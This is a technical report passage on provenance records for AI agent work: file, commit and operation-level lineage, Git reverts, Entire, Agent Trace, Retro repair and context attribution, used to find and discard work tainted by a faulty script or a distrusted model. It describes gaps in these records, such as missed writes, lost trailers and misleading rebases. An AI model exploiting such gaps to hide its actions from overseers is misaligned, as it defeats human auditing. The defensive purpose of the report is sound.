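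In a separate completeness test, they ran the workflow on two, four and eight computers with two container formats. Every output had a complete record in all six configurations. However, they checked only that each record was valid and contained the expected information and links, without comparing it with an independent list of the files each program had opened. The workflow's inputs and outputs were also specified in advance, which is rarely possible when an agent decides what to do as it goes.

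The overhead of recording is still unknown. TRACEs reduced intermediate storage by about 59 percent, but the reduction came from a container format that does not reserve unused space, not from the provenance records. The recorder was active in every run, so the timings do not show how much it slowed the work. Anderson and colleagues leave a comparison without recording to future work.

An embedded record is better for tracing where an artifact came from than for finding what later depended on it. A record written on day 10 cannot list a session that reads the artifact on day 20. To find all the dependents, the laboratory has to collect the records from later artifacts and search their lists of inputs, so it still needs a central index.

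Auge, Holitschke and Klettke (2026), in *ProvCards*, combine separate records with such an index. They create a small record for each dataset, processing step and responsible person, and store the records in a graph database. They tested this on a workflow with two processing scripts, adding cells to a computational notebook to write the records after each step. The records took up 6 kB in total. Laboratories could also reconstruct the records from ordinary logs, which would require fewer changes to their code, but the records would be only as complete as the logs.

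### Common failures and their signs

When several sessions share a folder, a recorder can have trouble telling which session changed which file. K-Dense BYOK allows up to ten chats in one project, all working in the same folder, and compares the folder's contents in the background. If two commands finish before the first comparison runs, the recorder cannot tell which command made which changes, so it labels the links between commands and files as inferred. During a discard, the laboratory has to treat each changed file as possible output of both commands. If one command used the faulty scoring script and the other cleaned unrelated data, the cleaned data will look affected too.

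The log can miss some writes. If a command starts and finishes before K-Dense BYOK completes its initial survey of the folder, the survey can include the command's output as if it already existed. A file version with no recorded writer suggests a missed write, while a high share of inferred links is a sign that sessions are interfering with one another. Giving each session its own folder prevents most of these problems. Sessions can then publish finished work to a shared folder that other agents can read but not change.

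A recorder that checks a folder at intervals can also miss versions that exist only briefly. Suppose it checks at 10:00 and 10:05. At 10:02 one session's program writes a table of faulty scores, at 10:03 an agent in a second session reads the table, and at 10:04 the first session replaces it with a corrected one. The check at 10:05 finds only the corrected version. If the recorder fingerprinted the table when the agent read it, the fingerprint will match no recorded write, which is a clear sign that a version is missing. If the agent read the table through a program instead, there may be no sign of the missing version.

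K-Dense BYOK checks a file's size and modification time for changes, so it misses a rewrite that preserves both. Changing a 10 to a 12 in a script leaves the size the same, and some copying tools restore the original timestamp. A laboratory can catch such changes by recomputing every file's fingerprint overnight and flagging any that changed without a recorded write.

A file that everyone uses causes the opposite problem, because the record links too much work together. Suppose all 1,000 agents in the running example read and update a common results table once a day, and the session with the faulty scoring script adds a row on day 10. File-level lineage then connects that session to all 20,000 sessions from day 11 to day 30, even if almost none of them used the row. Counting the readers of each file will reveal the problem before a fault occurs, and splitting the table, for example into one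 file per experiment, will fix it.

In DVC, a stage can depend on a single value in a settings file, such as the learning rate for training a model, instead of on the whole file. Changing another value in the file then does not affect that stage.

Leaving a busy file out of the record hides real dependencies. DVC's *Project Structure* notes that the tool can run much faster when it is told to ignore certain paths, but a laboratory should ignore only files that cannot influence results.

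File records also miss anything agents pass on by other means, such as a message, a database entry or a post in a shared forum. K-Dense BYOK does not yet record steps that run on rented remote computers. When its agent hands work to a helper agent, the application later reconstructs what happened from the helper's own record. If the helper passes part of the work to another helper, the main log omits that part.

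Other agent software keeps audit logs that were not designed to trace files. The ledger in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, records identities, actions and outcomes, but no file names or prompts, and users can query only the last 30 days. According to its documentation, information from a deleted session can also return through a later conversation or a direct write to a file. A laboratory could remove every file from a bad session, and an agent could still reintroduce the session's conclusions from a message.

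One sign of such a gap is a result with no recorded inputs. In the TRACEs workflow, only the containers of downloaded sequencing data had empty input lists, as expected for data from outside. An empty list for a table of experimental results would be suspicious. So would a number in a report if it appears in none of the files the report's author read and none of the author's recorded commands produced it. The laboratory can close much of this gap by having its messaging and database services save a file version of each item an agent receives, with a fingerprint and a link to the session that sent it.

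## Recording lineage by commit

Many laboratories already keep a partial commit-level record with almost no extra effort, because Git adds to it whenever an agent or a researcher commits code. But Git is designed to reconstruct earlier versions of a project, and a commit contains almost nothing about what its author relied on.

### What a commit contains

According to Git's documentation, every commit contains a snapshot of all the project's files, the IDs of its parent commits, a message, and an author and a committer, each with a timestamp. The first commit in a project has no parent, an ordinary commit has one, and a merge, which joins separate lines of work, has two or more. Git computes the difference between a commit and its parent when a user asks for it, rather than storing it. Unchanged files take up no extra space, because Git reuses the copies it already has.

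A commit's ID is a hash of its contents, which include its parents' IDs. Altering an old commit therefore changes the ID of every commit that descends from it, which gives the history much the same protection as a hash-chained log. The author's name is weaker evidence because Git takes it from the user's settings. 1,000 agents working under one account will appear as one author unless the laboratory sets a name for each session.

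The link from a commit to its parent records which version of the project came before, not what the new work depends on. As with helper.py, a faulty file can be in that version without the agent having used it. The agent may also have read a dataset outside the repository, a file on another branch or a message from another agent, none of which the parent contains. A laboratory that follows parent links from a fault will therefore mark every later commit on the branch as affected, and can still miss affected work elsewhere.

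A commit also omits anything the agent overwrote before committing. In the running example, each session produces 60 file versions but only eight commits. If an agent computes a score with one version of a script, edits the script and then commits the score with the edited script, the repository lacks the version that produced the score.

### What a revert removes

The usual way to undo a commit is the command "git revert". According to Git's manual, it reverses an earlier commit's changes and records the result as a new commit. This removes little, as an example shows. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and a model answers 80 of them, 60 correctly. Its accuracy should be 60/100, or 0.60.

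| Commit | Change |
|---|---|
| A | In score.py, replaces "correct / total" with "correct / answered" |
| B | Adds results.md, which gives the accuracy as 0.75 |
| C | In score.py, rounds the result to two decimal places, on the line that A changed |

If a researcher reverts A before anyone makes commit C, Git restores the correct formula and reports no problem. But results.md still contains 0.75. An agent computed that number with the faulty formula, and Git recorded only the resulting file, not the computation.

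Once C exists, reverting A causes a conflict, because C has changed the line that Git would restore. The researcher can edit the line by hand or revert C first, though that also removes the harmless rounding. Conflicts are a poor guide to the affected set, because they depend on whether two commits changed the same or neighbouring lines. Here, reverting A conflicts with C, which is sound, but not with B, which contains the wrong number.

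Reverting a merge in Git undoes its changes to the files but not its effect on the history, as Torvalds and Hamano (2008) explain in *How to revert a faulty merge*, which is still distributed with Git. Suppose a laboratory reverts a merge it distrusts, an agent adds a correction to the branch, and the laboratory merges the branch again. Git treats the earlier commits as already merged, so the second merge brings in only the correction. To get the earlier changes back, the laboratory has to revert the revert. If the agent has instead rebuilt the branch from scratch on top of the current project, reverting the revert is a mistake and is likely to cause many conflicts. A laboratory that uses reverts for quarantine should therefore record which merges it has reverted and how the agents repaired each branch.

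Reverted text also stays in the history, because Git never deletes a commit that a branch still leads to. An agent looking through old versions for a useful function could therefore copy the faulty one. Keeping the old commits preserves the evidence, but the laboratory needs another way to prevent reuse of the faulty code, such as an automatic check that rejects new code containing the function. Removing the commits would change the IDs of all later commits, and any results file that cited the old IDs would lose its link to the code.

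### Linking commits to sessions

The simplest addition is a session ID in each commit message. Danjou, in *Agent-Written Code Needs More Than Git*, describes a small program that does this for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It adds a trailer, a labelled line at the end of the message, with the ID of the session that made the commit. Danjou wrote the program after he lost a session in a reboot, along with the context for the agent's decisions.

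In graph terms, the trailer adds an arrow from a session to each of its commits. A laboratory can then find all eight commits from the session that wrote the faulty scoring script, but not the 50 sessions that read the script, because the trailer doesn't record reads. Danjou's program doesn't save the transcript either, so if the agent's software deletes it, the ID no longer points to a transcript. He adds that the program doesn't handle work spread over several sessions.

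Entire, a company founded by GitHub's former chief executive Thomas Dohmke, saves the session as well. Its open-source program installs hooks, commands that the agent's software and Git run automatically at set moments. For *How Entire Works Under the Hood*, Danjou had Claude Code explain an early version of the source code. In that account, a hook saves a snapshot of the project whenever the agent finishes a turn, unless nothing has changed since the last snapshot. The snapshots go on a shadow branch, a temporary branch separate from the developer's own. Identical files in several snapshots share one stored copy, as in ordinary commits.

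When the agent or developer commits, Entire creates a permanent checkpoint containing the transcript, the prompts and a summary of which lines the agent wrote and which a person wrote. Entire stores the checkpoint away from the project's own branches and writes its ID in a trailer on the commit. It originally put all checkpoints on one shared metadata branch. According to Entire's *Checkpoint storage*, new installations since version 0.10.0 give each checkpoint its own reference, a named pointer in the repository, so many agents can save at once without competing to update the same branch.

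These checkpoints add arrows from sessions to commits, files and lines, but not for reads. According to Entire's documentation, one session can produce many checkpoints, and one checkpoint can draw on several sessions. In the version Danjou examined, the list of files came from the agent's calls to its writing and editing tools.

The transcript contains the agent's other tool calls and shell commands, so a laboratory could search it for reads of the scoring script. The search would cover about as much as a file-level log built from tool calls, so it would miss sessions that only ran programs that loaded the script. It would also depend on each session making a commit, because Entire makes permanent checkpoints only at commits. An agent that read the script, posted its conclusions in a forum and committed nothing would leave only temporary data.

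A checkpoint can also fail to reach the shared repository. If the laboratory's checkpoint store is unreachable, Entire prints a warning but still allows the code to be shared. Other agents can then build on code whose record exists on only one machine. A laboratory that relies on these checkpoints should count the unsent ones, which Entire's status command reports, and perhaps refuse to merge a branch until the count is zero.

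Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, published the draft specification *Agent Trace* (2026), a common format for attribution records. Version 0.1.0 ties ranges of lines in a file to the conversation that produced them. An entry might record that lines 42 to 67 of a file in a particular commit came from a particular conversation with a particular model. It can also label the writer as human, AI, mixed or unknown. To trace a line's origin, a user looks up the commit that last changed it in Git, then finds the range containing the line in that commit's trace.

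This procedure would give a misleading result for score.py. Commit C was the last to change the faulty line, so the trace would lead to the conversation that added the rounding. The wrong formula came from the conversation that belongs to commit A, which the user would find only by going back through the line's earlier versions.

Agent Trace adds arrows from conversations to the lines they produced, but it has no field for what the AI read during a conversation. A laboratory could list the reads in the free-form metadata field, but other tools would not be able to interpret the list. A valid record can also contain as little as a time and the fact that an AI wrote lines 1 to 50 of a file, without naming the model, the conversation or the commit. Such a record would be almost useless in a discard, so a laboratory adopting the format should make those optional fields compulsory.

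An optional hash of each range can help to recognise code that someone has moved. The specification's example uses an eight-character hash, which allows about 4.3 billion values. If each of the 1.8 million file versions in the running example contained one range, and no two ranges had the same text, nearly 400 pairs of ranges would share a hash by chance. A longer hash avoids these chance matches.

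The format is still new. Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026), an April entry in the consultancy's guide to new technology, reports early interest from teams and rates the format "Assess". Cognition (2026), a coding-agent company that supports the specification, suggests attaching traces to changes smaller than a commit, which would record writes in more detail but would not add a record of reads.

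### Practices that erase detail

Many teams squash a branch when they merge it, combining all its commits into one, so a session's eight commits appear on the main branch as a single change. If the team then deletes the branch and nothing else points to the original commits, Git may eventually delete them. A laboratory can prevent this by keeping the branch or putting a permanent tag on its last commit.

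Squashing can also remove the link to the session. Danjou writes that the trailers disappear, whereas Scarlett (2026), in *The Entire CLI*, says the link can survive. The accounts probably differ because hosting services write the combined message differently. By default, GitLab drops the trailers of the original commits, and Entire's documentation tells users to change the message template to include them. A laboratory can check whether the link survives in a few minutes by squashing a branch and reading the resulting message.

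Rebasing copies a series of commits onto a new starting point. The copies have new IDs, so records filed under the old IDs no longer match. Entire gives this as one reason for using trailers instead of Git notes, which attach comments to a commit's ID. The Agent Trace specification leaves the handling of rebases and merges to each implementation. One implementation, *agentdiff*, gives every trace its own ID and treats the commit's ID as extra information, so the trace survives a rebase, but a program still has to connect it to the new commit.

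A rebase can also make it look as if an agent worked from a different version of the project. Suppose an agent computes results with the faulty scoring script, and another agent then corrects the script on the main branch. If the first agent rebases, its results appear after the correction in the history, as if it had used the corrected script. A laboratory that trusted the order of commits would leave the wrong results in place. The two times in each commit offer a partial check, because Git normally keeps the author time during a rebase but updates the committer time. A commit whose author time is earlier than its parent's committer time is worth checking.

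When a commit contains several changes, it is hard to undo only one of them. If an agent works all day and commits once, that commit might contain a bug fix, a new dataset loader and a faulty scoring function, and reverting it removes all three. Torvalds and Hamano describe the same difficulty with a reverted merge, which amounts to one large commit, so a developer cannot search through smaller steps to locate a problem. They advise finding the commit responsible and reverting only that one where possible. A laboratory can make this easier by instructing agents to commit each change separately, but an agent may not do so consistently, so somebody should check a sample of commits.

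Commits often leave out large files. Deleting a file does not shrink a Git repository, because the old version remains in the history, according to lecture slides from UT Austin. Laboratories therefore tend to keep datasets, model weights and experiment output elsewhere. The repository may contain a small file that identifies the data, as with DVC, or nothing at all, so reverting a commit does not by itself restore the data. Git does not record an experiment that writes its results straight to a database.

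Laboratories can recover some of this information by having each program write the current commit's ID into its results. The ID identifies every file in the project at that moment, so it covers all the project code that the program could have loaded, though not its data or outside libraries. This works only if the agent commits all its changes before starting the program. The ID also doesn't record which files the program used, so every result computed while the project contained the faulty script will look affected, whether or not the program used the script.

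### How repositories cope with agent traffic

Agents can commit often only if the repository accepts their work quickly. Otherwise they may commit changes in large batches, which are harder to separate later. Hosting services are already under strain. GitHub's weekly commits have grown, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that its load rose about 3.5-fold over two years. It quotes GitHub as explaining that a single pull request can involve file storage, permissions, search, notifications and databases, so a delay in one can spread to the others.

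Many agents pushing to one repository can also delay one another. Cursor's *Git at any scale* explains that most hosting services keep copies of a repository on several servers and accept a push only when a majority of the servers acknowledge it. GitHub (2021) described locking a repository while it checked that the copies matched. In very large repositories, the lock could last 20 to 30 seconds. GitHub cut this to under one second by doing the slow part of the check before locking the repository.

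In the running example, 1,000 agents make 8,000 commits a day. Spread evenly, that is one every 11 seconds, so a 25-second lock would hold up two pushes, while a one-second lock would rarely be noticeable. Rickard, in *Pushing 4.7M Commits an Hour*, mentions a software rewrite that averaged 695 commits an hour for two weeks, about twice the rate in the example.

The reported capacities of newer services are much higher. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports a test in which Entire's hosting network accepted 586 pushes a second. Entire says the test used 128 simulated agents pushing small files for two minutes, each to its own branch. Rickard says his server accepted 4.79 million pushes an hour to one repository, or about 1,330 a second, across 1,408 branches. Both figures come from the people selling or building the service. They are also weak evidence about merging, since agents that push to separate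 branches do not have to reconcile their changes.

Merging is likely to be the tighter limit. If every agent in the example merges once a day, there will be a merge every 86 seconds on average. If the automatic tests take ten minutes, about seven changes will be waiting or under test at any time. The host can save time by testing changes in groups, but grouping carries risks, as GitHub's merge-queue fault in April 2026 showed.

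Branches also take up disk space. LWN, a news site about free software, reports that each Git reference normally has its own file, which uses about 4 KB on a typical disk. One branch for each of the 30,000 sessions would use about 120 MB, and one reference for each of 240,000 commits would use nearly 1 GB. Git can save space by packing many references into one file, but this takes extra computation. The laboratory could instead give every session a separate repository, and Cloudflare's *Artifacts* describes a service built to hold millions of them. The laboratory would then need its own index of which work passed from one repository to another.

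### When commit records are enough

Commit-level records are sufficient if each agent works on an isolated branch and the laboratory accepts or rejects the branch as a whole before anyone else uses it. Until then, nothing outside the branch depends on it, so a fault affects only that branch. If a reviewer had caught the scoring fault before the merge, the laboratory would have rejected one branch with eight commits. The session ID would have shown which model to examine, and a tag on the rejected branch would have preserved the evidence.

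This could cover a large share of discards. Rickard expects successful teams to throw away far more code than they merge. Isolating an agent's work in Git also adds little overhead. The agent can have its own worktree, a separate working folder attached to the same repository, and the UT Austin slides note that creating one does not duplicate the stored file contents.

However, a worktree does not stop agents from reading one another's work. All the worktrees of a repository share the same stored files and branches, so an agent can open another's unfinished branch unless the laboratory blocks access. Separate copies of the repository with separate permissions are safer. The laboratory also has to keep agents from writing to shared datasets, databases and forums before the review, because deleting a branch does not remove what they wrote there.

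After a merge, the laboratory can use the commit record to list the later sessions that started from a version containing the faulty script. If agents start each day from the latest main branch, the list includes all 20,000 sessions from day 11 to day 30, although only 50 read the script. Searching the committed code for the function's name would shorten the list, but it would miss any agent that called the function in a one-off command and saved only the score.

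## Recording lineage by operation

Operation-level records can shorten the list of suspect sessions because they contain the individual steps through which a file affected other work. A laboratory can record these steps as calls to tools and language models, as system calls, or both.

A log of system calls shows which files a program opened. If the model runs on another company's servers, the log usually shows only an encrypted exchange, without the prompt or the reply. A laboratory that also records prompts and replies can connect the two records by noting which process each tool call started.

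### Tool calls and model calls

Agent software often logs prompts and replies, but separately from the records of the simulations and data processing around the agent. This makes it hard to trace the effects of a bad reply on later results. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji et al., 2025) extends the PROV standard to combine both kinds of record in one graph.

PROV-AGENT records each use of a tool as an activity with inputs and outputs. It records each call to a language model as a separate activity, linked to the prompt, the reply, and the model's name, provider and settings. If a tool relied on a model's reply, it also links the tool's activity to the model call. Ordinary tasks such as simulations are linked in the same way, so a single query can trace a measurement through a prompt and a reply to a decision, and then to whatever used the decision.

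To record lineage by operation, a programmer adds a one-line marker to each tool's code and sends model calls through a wrapper. Coverage depends on the programmer, because a tool without the marker leaves no record. If a marked tool starts another program, the record includes only the tool's own inputs and outputs.

The test case is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Sensors measure each layer as the machine prints it, and a physics model on a supercomputer predicts the effect of possible settings for the next layer. A scoring task rates the options, and an agent uses GPT-4o to choose one. Each decision is an input to the next, so a mistake on one layer can affect all the later ones.

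Souza and colleagues show how to answer five questions from the graph. Some trace backwards, for example from a surprising decision to the prompt and reply behind it. Others trace forwards to everything a faulty decision may have influenced, and these are the ones used to decide what to discard. In this workflow, a forward search from layer 2 would return the decision for every later layer, and a print can have thousands of layers. The graph can't show which of those decisions would have been different without the mistake.

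The evaluation is preliminary. It used a workflow that imitates the planned one, because the live connection between the sensors and the simulation was unfinished. Souza and colleagues do not report how complete the records were or how much the recording slowed the work. The delay is probably small compared with a model call that takes several seconds. Storage needs more care because an agent usually resends its earlier messages with every model call, so a recorder that saves each prompt in full stores the same text many times. The recorder can avoid this by saving each message once and listing which messages each prompt contained.

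Many laboratories will have only ordinary agent logs, which list events in order but rarely include links between them. *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that reconstructs these links afterwards. The program adds a link when a later tool call names something that an earlier call produced, such as a file name, a web address or an identifier. It stores weaker clues, such as a shared number or search term, as candidate links. A language model can then propose changes to the graph of links, but the program rejects any that contradict the order of events. It also keeps the model's changes distinguishable from the exact matches.

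In the example with helper.py, an exact match would connect the agent's command to the script. The number 0.71 in the results note would be only a clue, since another calculation could have produced it. Wu and colleagues have marked 234 true links by hand in ten logs to test the method, but they have not yet published its accuracy. Reconstruction is a reasonable way to examine old logs, but recording links as they arise is safer for new work.

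### How Retro records and repairs a computer

The most complete demonstration of repair from system calls is Retro, a program that removes the effects of a break-in from a Linux computer while keeping the legitimate work done since. Kim, Wang and colleagues presented it in *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (2010), and *Automatic intrusion recovery with system-wide history* (Kim, 2014) describes it at greater length.

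During normal use, Retro takes periodic snapshots of the file system and logs the system calls that create dependencies, in enough detail to run them again. From these records it builds an action history graph, whose nodes are either data, such as files, or running programs. Each action, such as a read or a write, links a program to data.

Retro can also represent the same thing at several levels of detail, which Kim calls refinement. For example, many programs keep temporary files in one shared directory. If the graph had a single node for the directory, all those programs would seem to depend on one another, so Retro adds a node for each file name. It also divides a program into its system calls and some of its functions, so it can rerun a small part without restarting the whole program.

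Kim explains the repair with an example in which an attacker, Eve, adds an account for herself to a computer's password file. The administrator later adds an account for a legitimate user, Alice, and Alice logs in. By the time anyone notices Eve, both of these legitimate actions have relied on the file she changed.

1. The administrator identifies the action that began the attack, here Eve's write to the password file. Retro offers a tool to help with the search but does not detect attacks itself.
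2. Retro replaces that action in the graph with a harmless one, in this case a write of zero bytes.
3. It returns the password file to the last snapshot before the attack. Files that the attack did not affect stay as they are.
4. It goes through the later actions that used the file, in their original order. The command that created Alice's account had read the file with Eve's entry in it, so its input has changed. Retro runs the command again, and Alice's account goes into the clean file.
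5. It checks Alice's login. The function that looked up her password had read the whole file, so Retro reruns the function. The function returns the same entry for Alice as before, so Retro leaves the rest of her login alone, along with everything she did afterwards.

The check in the last step is called a predicate. It compares an action's inputs after the repair with the original inputs, and if they match in the respects that matter, the repair goes no further along that path. In one real attack, the intruder changed the administrator's password. Retro repaired one process, two functions and four files with predicates, compared with 430 processes, 20 functions and 274 files without them.

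Predicates help only when the inputs are unchanged. In another test, the researchers replaced the program that handles remote logins with a malicious copy. Every later login used the bad program, so Retro repaired 530 processes and 303 files with or without predicates.

Rerunning a command can also produce a new difference. Linux gives each account a number, and Alice's number depended on whether Eve's account already existed. A simple rerun would have given Alice a different number and forced Retro to repeat her whole session. To avoid this, Retro first tries to create the account under its original number. A research laboratory would meet similar cases, for example when a program numbers its output files by counting the ones already in the folder.

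Retro's method would suit the programs that agents ran in the case of the faulty scoring script. After someone corrected the script, the laboratory could rerun each program that had loaded it. If a program never called the faulty function, its output should be the same as before, and the repair could stop there. This would apply to the programs in 40 of the 50 sessions.

The agents themselves are harder to repair in this way. When a repaired program would send different data over the network, Retro pauses so that a person can decide whether to ignore the difference, send the new data or redo the exchange by hand. An agent that relies on a remote model could cause this pause at every step where its prompt changed.

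Retro also assumes that the attacker cannot alter the core of the operating system or the logs. A laboratory that might later distrust one of its models should therefore not give that model's agents administrator rights on the machines that record them. It should also restrict who can read the logs, because they can contain passwords that the computer would not otherwise have kept.

### The comparison with Taser

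Taser, a 2005 system, also follows dependencies from an attack, but it rolls back the files it reaches instead of rerunning the legitimate work. Users can choose among four policies that differ in which dependencies they ignore. The 2014 thesis compares Taser and Retro on six attack scenarios from Taser's original evaluation.

| System and policy | Scenarios in which it undid legitimate work | Scenarios in which it missed part of the attack |
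|---|---|---|
| Taser, following every dependency | 6 | 0 |
| Taser, ignoring signals and messages between programs | 5 | 0 |
| Taser, also ignoring file names and attributes | 2 | 1 |
| Taser, also ignoring file contents | 0 | 4 |
| Retro | 0 | 0 |

In Taser's results, each time more arrows were left out of the graph, some legitimate work was spared, but the last two policies also left parts of attacks in place. No policy handled all six scenarios correctly.

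Retro avoided both errors largely because it could rerun legitimate work. In one scenario, an attacker changed some records in a database, and a legitimate user later ran a script that updated others. Retro restored the database to its state before the attack, then reran the user's script to recover the updates that the rollback had removed.

In two of the six scenarios, Retro needed help from a person. In one, the administrator had to confirm that Retro could drop an attacker's login session. In the other, a web browser had a bad plug-in, and Retro could not repeat the browsing, so the user had to redo it or accept the loss. The user accepted the loss, knowing that the browser had saved nothing worth keeping.

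Six small scenarios on single computers are limited evidence for a laboratory with 1,000 agents. In all of them, the administrator also knew where the attack began. The comparison does show that complete records are not enough by themselves, because Taser, under its first policy, followed every dependency and still undid legitimate work in every scenario.

### What Retro's recording cost

Retro slowed programs by 35 to 127 percent and produced 4 to 150 GB of logs a day on each machine, depending on the workload. The researchers measured this on 2010 hardware, a 2.8 GHz Intel Core i7 with 8 GB of memory.

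| Work | Without Retro | With Retro, one core | With Retro, two cores | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building the Linux kernel | 295 seconds | 557 seconds | 351 seconds | 761 MB |
| Serving small web pages for one minute | 7,260 requests a second | 3,195 | 5,453 | 98 MB |
| Running a website for submitting conference papers | 20.4 requests a second | 15.1 | 20.0 | 81 MB |

The kernel build was meant as an extreme case, because it starts many small programs that constantly read and write files. It produced 5.7 million recorded actions, with about 134 bytes of log for each. The paper-submission site spent more of its time computing, so it made fewer system calls for the same amount of work and slowed down less. AI research probably includes both kinds of work. An agent that compiles and tests code resembles the kernel build, while a training run that computes for minutes between saved files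 should produce few system calls.

A second processor core removed much of the delay, because it could handle the logging while the first continued the task. Modern machines have many more cores, so the percentages from 2010 are a rough guide at best. The number of system calls in a given task has probably changed less than hardware speed.

Retro also reduces the overhead of recording by leaving some of the work until a repair. When a program reads a file, Retro saves a hash of the data instead of the data itself. During a repair, it can hash the input again and compare the two hashes to see whether the input has changed.

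For a few programs that always produce the same output from the same input, such as the compiler, Retro logs which files they read and wrote but not the data itself. This makes the log smaller, but Retro can no longer check or rerun individual reads or writes inside these programs. If any input is suspect, Retro has to rerun the whole program. The record of dependencies is still complete, so the risk of missing contamination does not increase. The smaller log is worthwhile if repairs are rare and the program takes little compute to run.

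A laboratory could treat its data-processing scripts the same way, as long as it fixes their random seeds and library versions. But it should save a language model's replies in full, because repeating a call can produce a different reply.

Retro found the affected actions quickly even in a large log. It repaired a small attack in 0.3 seconds when the log contained nothing else, and in 4.7 seconds when the log also contained the kernel build and was about 10,000 times larger. Repair time depended mainly on how much the attack had affected. How long the laboratory keeps the log is a larger limitation, because Retro cannot undo an attack once the entries from that time are deleted.

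### Dependency explosion

System-call records show what a program read and wrote, but not which input led to which output, and more storage cannot fix this. Assuming that every output depends on every earlier input is reasonable for a program that runs briefly and does one job, but it links much unrelated work when a program runs for days. *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (2020) notes that a node with *m* inputs and *n* outputs has up to *m* × *n* possible flows. A program that read 200 files and wrote 50 could therefore have up to 10,000.

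Researchers call this dependency explosion. Lee, Zhang and Xu, in *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*, describe a user who clicks a link in a fraudulent email and downloads a malicious program. The browser and mail program had both been running for some time. The system-call log linked the browser to 225 network connections, any of which could have been the source of the download, and the mail program to all 14 emails that had arrived. Choosing the connection closest in time to the download would have wrongly pointed to Google, because the browser saved files with a delay and loaded several pages at once.

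Lee and colleagues' remedy, BEEP, divides a long-running program into units. They examined 94 such programs, including web servers, browsers and text editors, and found that all are built around loops. On each pass through the loop, the program handles one request, email or keystroke. BEEP treats each pass as a separate node in the graph, so an output depends only on the inputs of its own pass and of any earlier pass that handed work to it.

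To find the loops, BEEP observes the program during a few training runs on typical tasks. It also looks for places in memory where one pass leaves work for another, as when a browser loads a page in one pass and saves a file from it in a later one. It then modifies the program to log the start of each pass and the use of those places in memory.

In a day-long trial on one laptop, a colleague of the researchers broke in and altered the command line's history file, which the command line reads at every login. Tracing the attack forwards through the ordinary system-call log therefore implicated everything the owner did after logging in again, a total of 348 processes and 512 files. With BEEP's units, the trace contained four processes and one file, because the pass that read the history file had sent no data to the passes that started other programs.

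Lee and colleagues also traced 100 randomly chosen files back to their origins. For 74 of them, the graph from ordinary system calls was more than ten times as large as the graph from BEEP. BEEP slowed programs by less than 1.4 percent and made the log about 12 percent larger on average. Both figures are in addition to the overhead of logging system calls.

BEEP can divide work into units incorrectly if its training runs miss a route by which one pass hands work to another. It may then leave out a real dependency, and a discard would miss whatever lay beyond it. *MPI*, a later system, avoids training runs by having programmers mark the tasks in the code. In its authors' tests, it also used less time and storage than BEEP. *HADES* (2024) uses coarser units, one for each login session, and can trace activity from one machine to another. In a related project, *Selective logging for accurate,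 space efficient forensic analysis and reducible execution replay*, Lee reduced the size of system-call logs about tenfold by deleting records of objects that nothing could reach any longer.

### Why language-model agents bring the problem back

An AI agent also runs in a loop. On each pass, the model receives the context and chooses an action, and the software carries it out and adds the result to the context. The context normally includes all the earlier text, any part of which may influence the next output. Logging each pass as a unit would be easy, but it would not separate the work as it does for a mail program, which can handle one email without using the text of the previous one.

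In the running example, a session has 400 tool calls. If each call may depend on the result of any earlier call, there are 400 × 399 / 2 = 79,800 possible dependencies. A complete log of tool calls shows that each earlier result was in the context, but not which results affected the later call.

For example, if an agent opened the faulty scoring script and later wrote its own function with the same mistake, the log would be the same whether the agent had copied the mistake or made it independently.

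Rerunning a step and comparing the outputs, as Retro does, is less conclusive here. If the agent writes something different when the script is missing from its context, the cause may be the missing script or the model's ordinary randomness. The laboratory would have to repeat the step several times with and without the script to tell which it was.

Under the strict rule, the laboratory would suspect everything an agent did after opening the script. That would be about 1,500 file versions if the 50 sessions opened the script halfway through on average and wrote files at a steady rate. This is half the number it would discard by removing the sessions whole, but only about 60 versions depend on the faulty scores. Unless the laboratory can find out which inputs mattered, it loses much of the precision of operation-level records.

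Many agents start every session by reading a file of project instructions or notes from earlier sessions, and this kind of file has the worst effect. A single bad entry in it makes all their later work suspect, much as the altered history file did in the BEEP trial, but here there are no separate units to limit the damage.

### Tracing influence within an agent's context

Several groups have tried to identify which parts of a context led to a given output. *TracLLM* (2025) lists debugging and investigating attacks among the uses. The methods that *AttnTrace* (2025) reviews differ mainly in the evidence they use. Perturbation methods remove pieces of the context and measure how much the probability of the output changes. Gradient methods calculate how sensitive the output is to each word. Citation methods prompt a language model to name the texts that support the output, and this evidence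 is about as good as the declared links in K-Dense BYOK.

Perturbation is the most direct test, but it requires running the model many times for each output. It can also fail when the context contains the same information twice. If an agent has read both the faulty script and a note that repeats its formula, removing only one of them may not change the output, so both will appear harmless.

*Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran et al., September 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,396 questions about agents' actions, such as which rule led an agent to cancel a flight reservation, or where the agent got the reservation number. These two questions can have different answers even though they concern the same action. For each question, annotators marked the step where the relevant information first appeared and the later steps that carried it to the action.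 GPT-5.6 helped draft these annotations, and people checked them.

The researchers' own method does not need access to the model that acted. Three small open models read the log and compare the agent's action with an alternative that lacks the feature in question. Each model then ranks the earlier steps by how strongly they affect the choice between the two actions and by how closely their wording matches the question. If the three models rank different steps as the most likely source, another language model picks from the leading candidates. The table shows the results on the 1,041 questions the researchers reserved for the main test.

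| Method | Correct source | All intermediate steps exactly right | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three small models combined | 64.5% | 29.8% | 7.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked directly | 60.4% | 30.1% | 14.1 |
| GPT-4.1, asked directly | 57.1% | 26.7% | 10.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, asked directly | 55.6% | 27.7% | 36.9 |

Two perturbation methods, run on the same small models, ranked the correct source first in only 32 to 45 percent of cases. Newer large models might do better than the ones in the table, but the test was easier than a research log in some respects. The agents' histories averaged about 40 steps, a tenth as many as a session in the running example, and every question had exactly one correct source.

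Tracing a faulty script also runs in the opposite direction from tracing a discard, because the laboratory wants to know which later actions the script influenced. It would have to ask about each of those actions in turn. With 50 sessions and 200 later tool calls in each, that makes 10,000 questions, or about 20 hours at 7.4 seconds each. The time is manageable, but the answers would be hard to use. The method always ranks some step first, so it can suggest that the script was the most likely source of an action, but it cannot establish that the script had no influence. Liu and colleagues say that their results describe the visible history and do not reveal causes inside the model.

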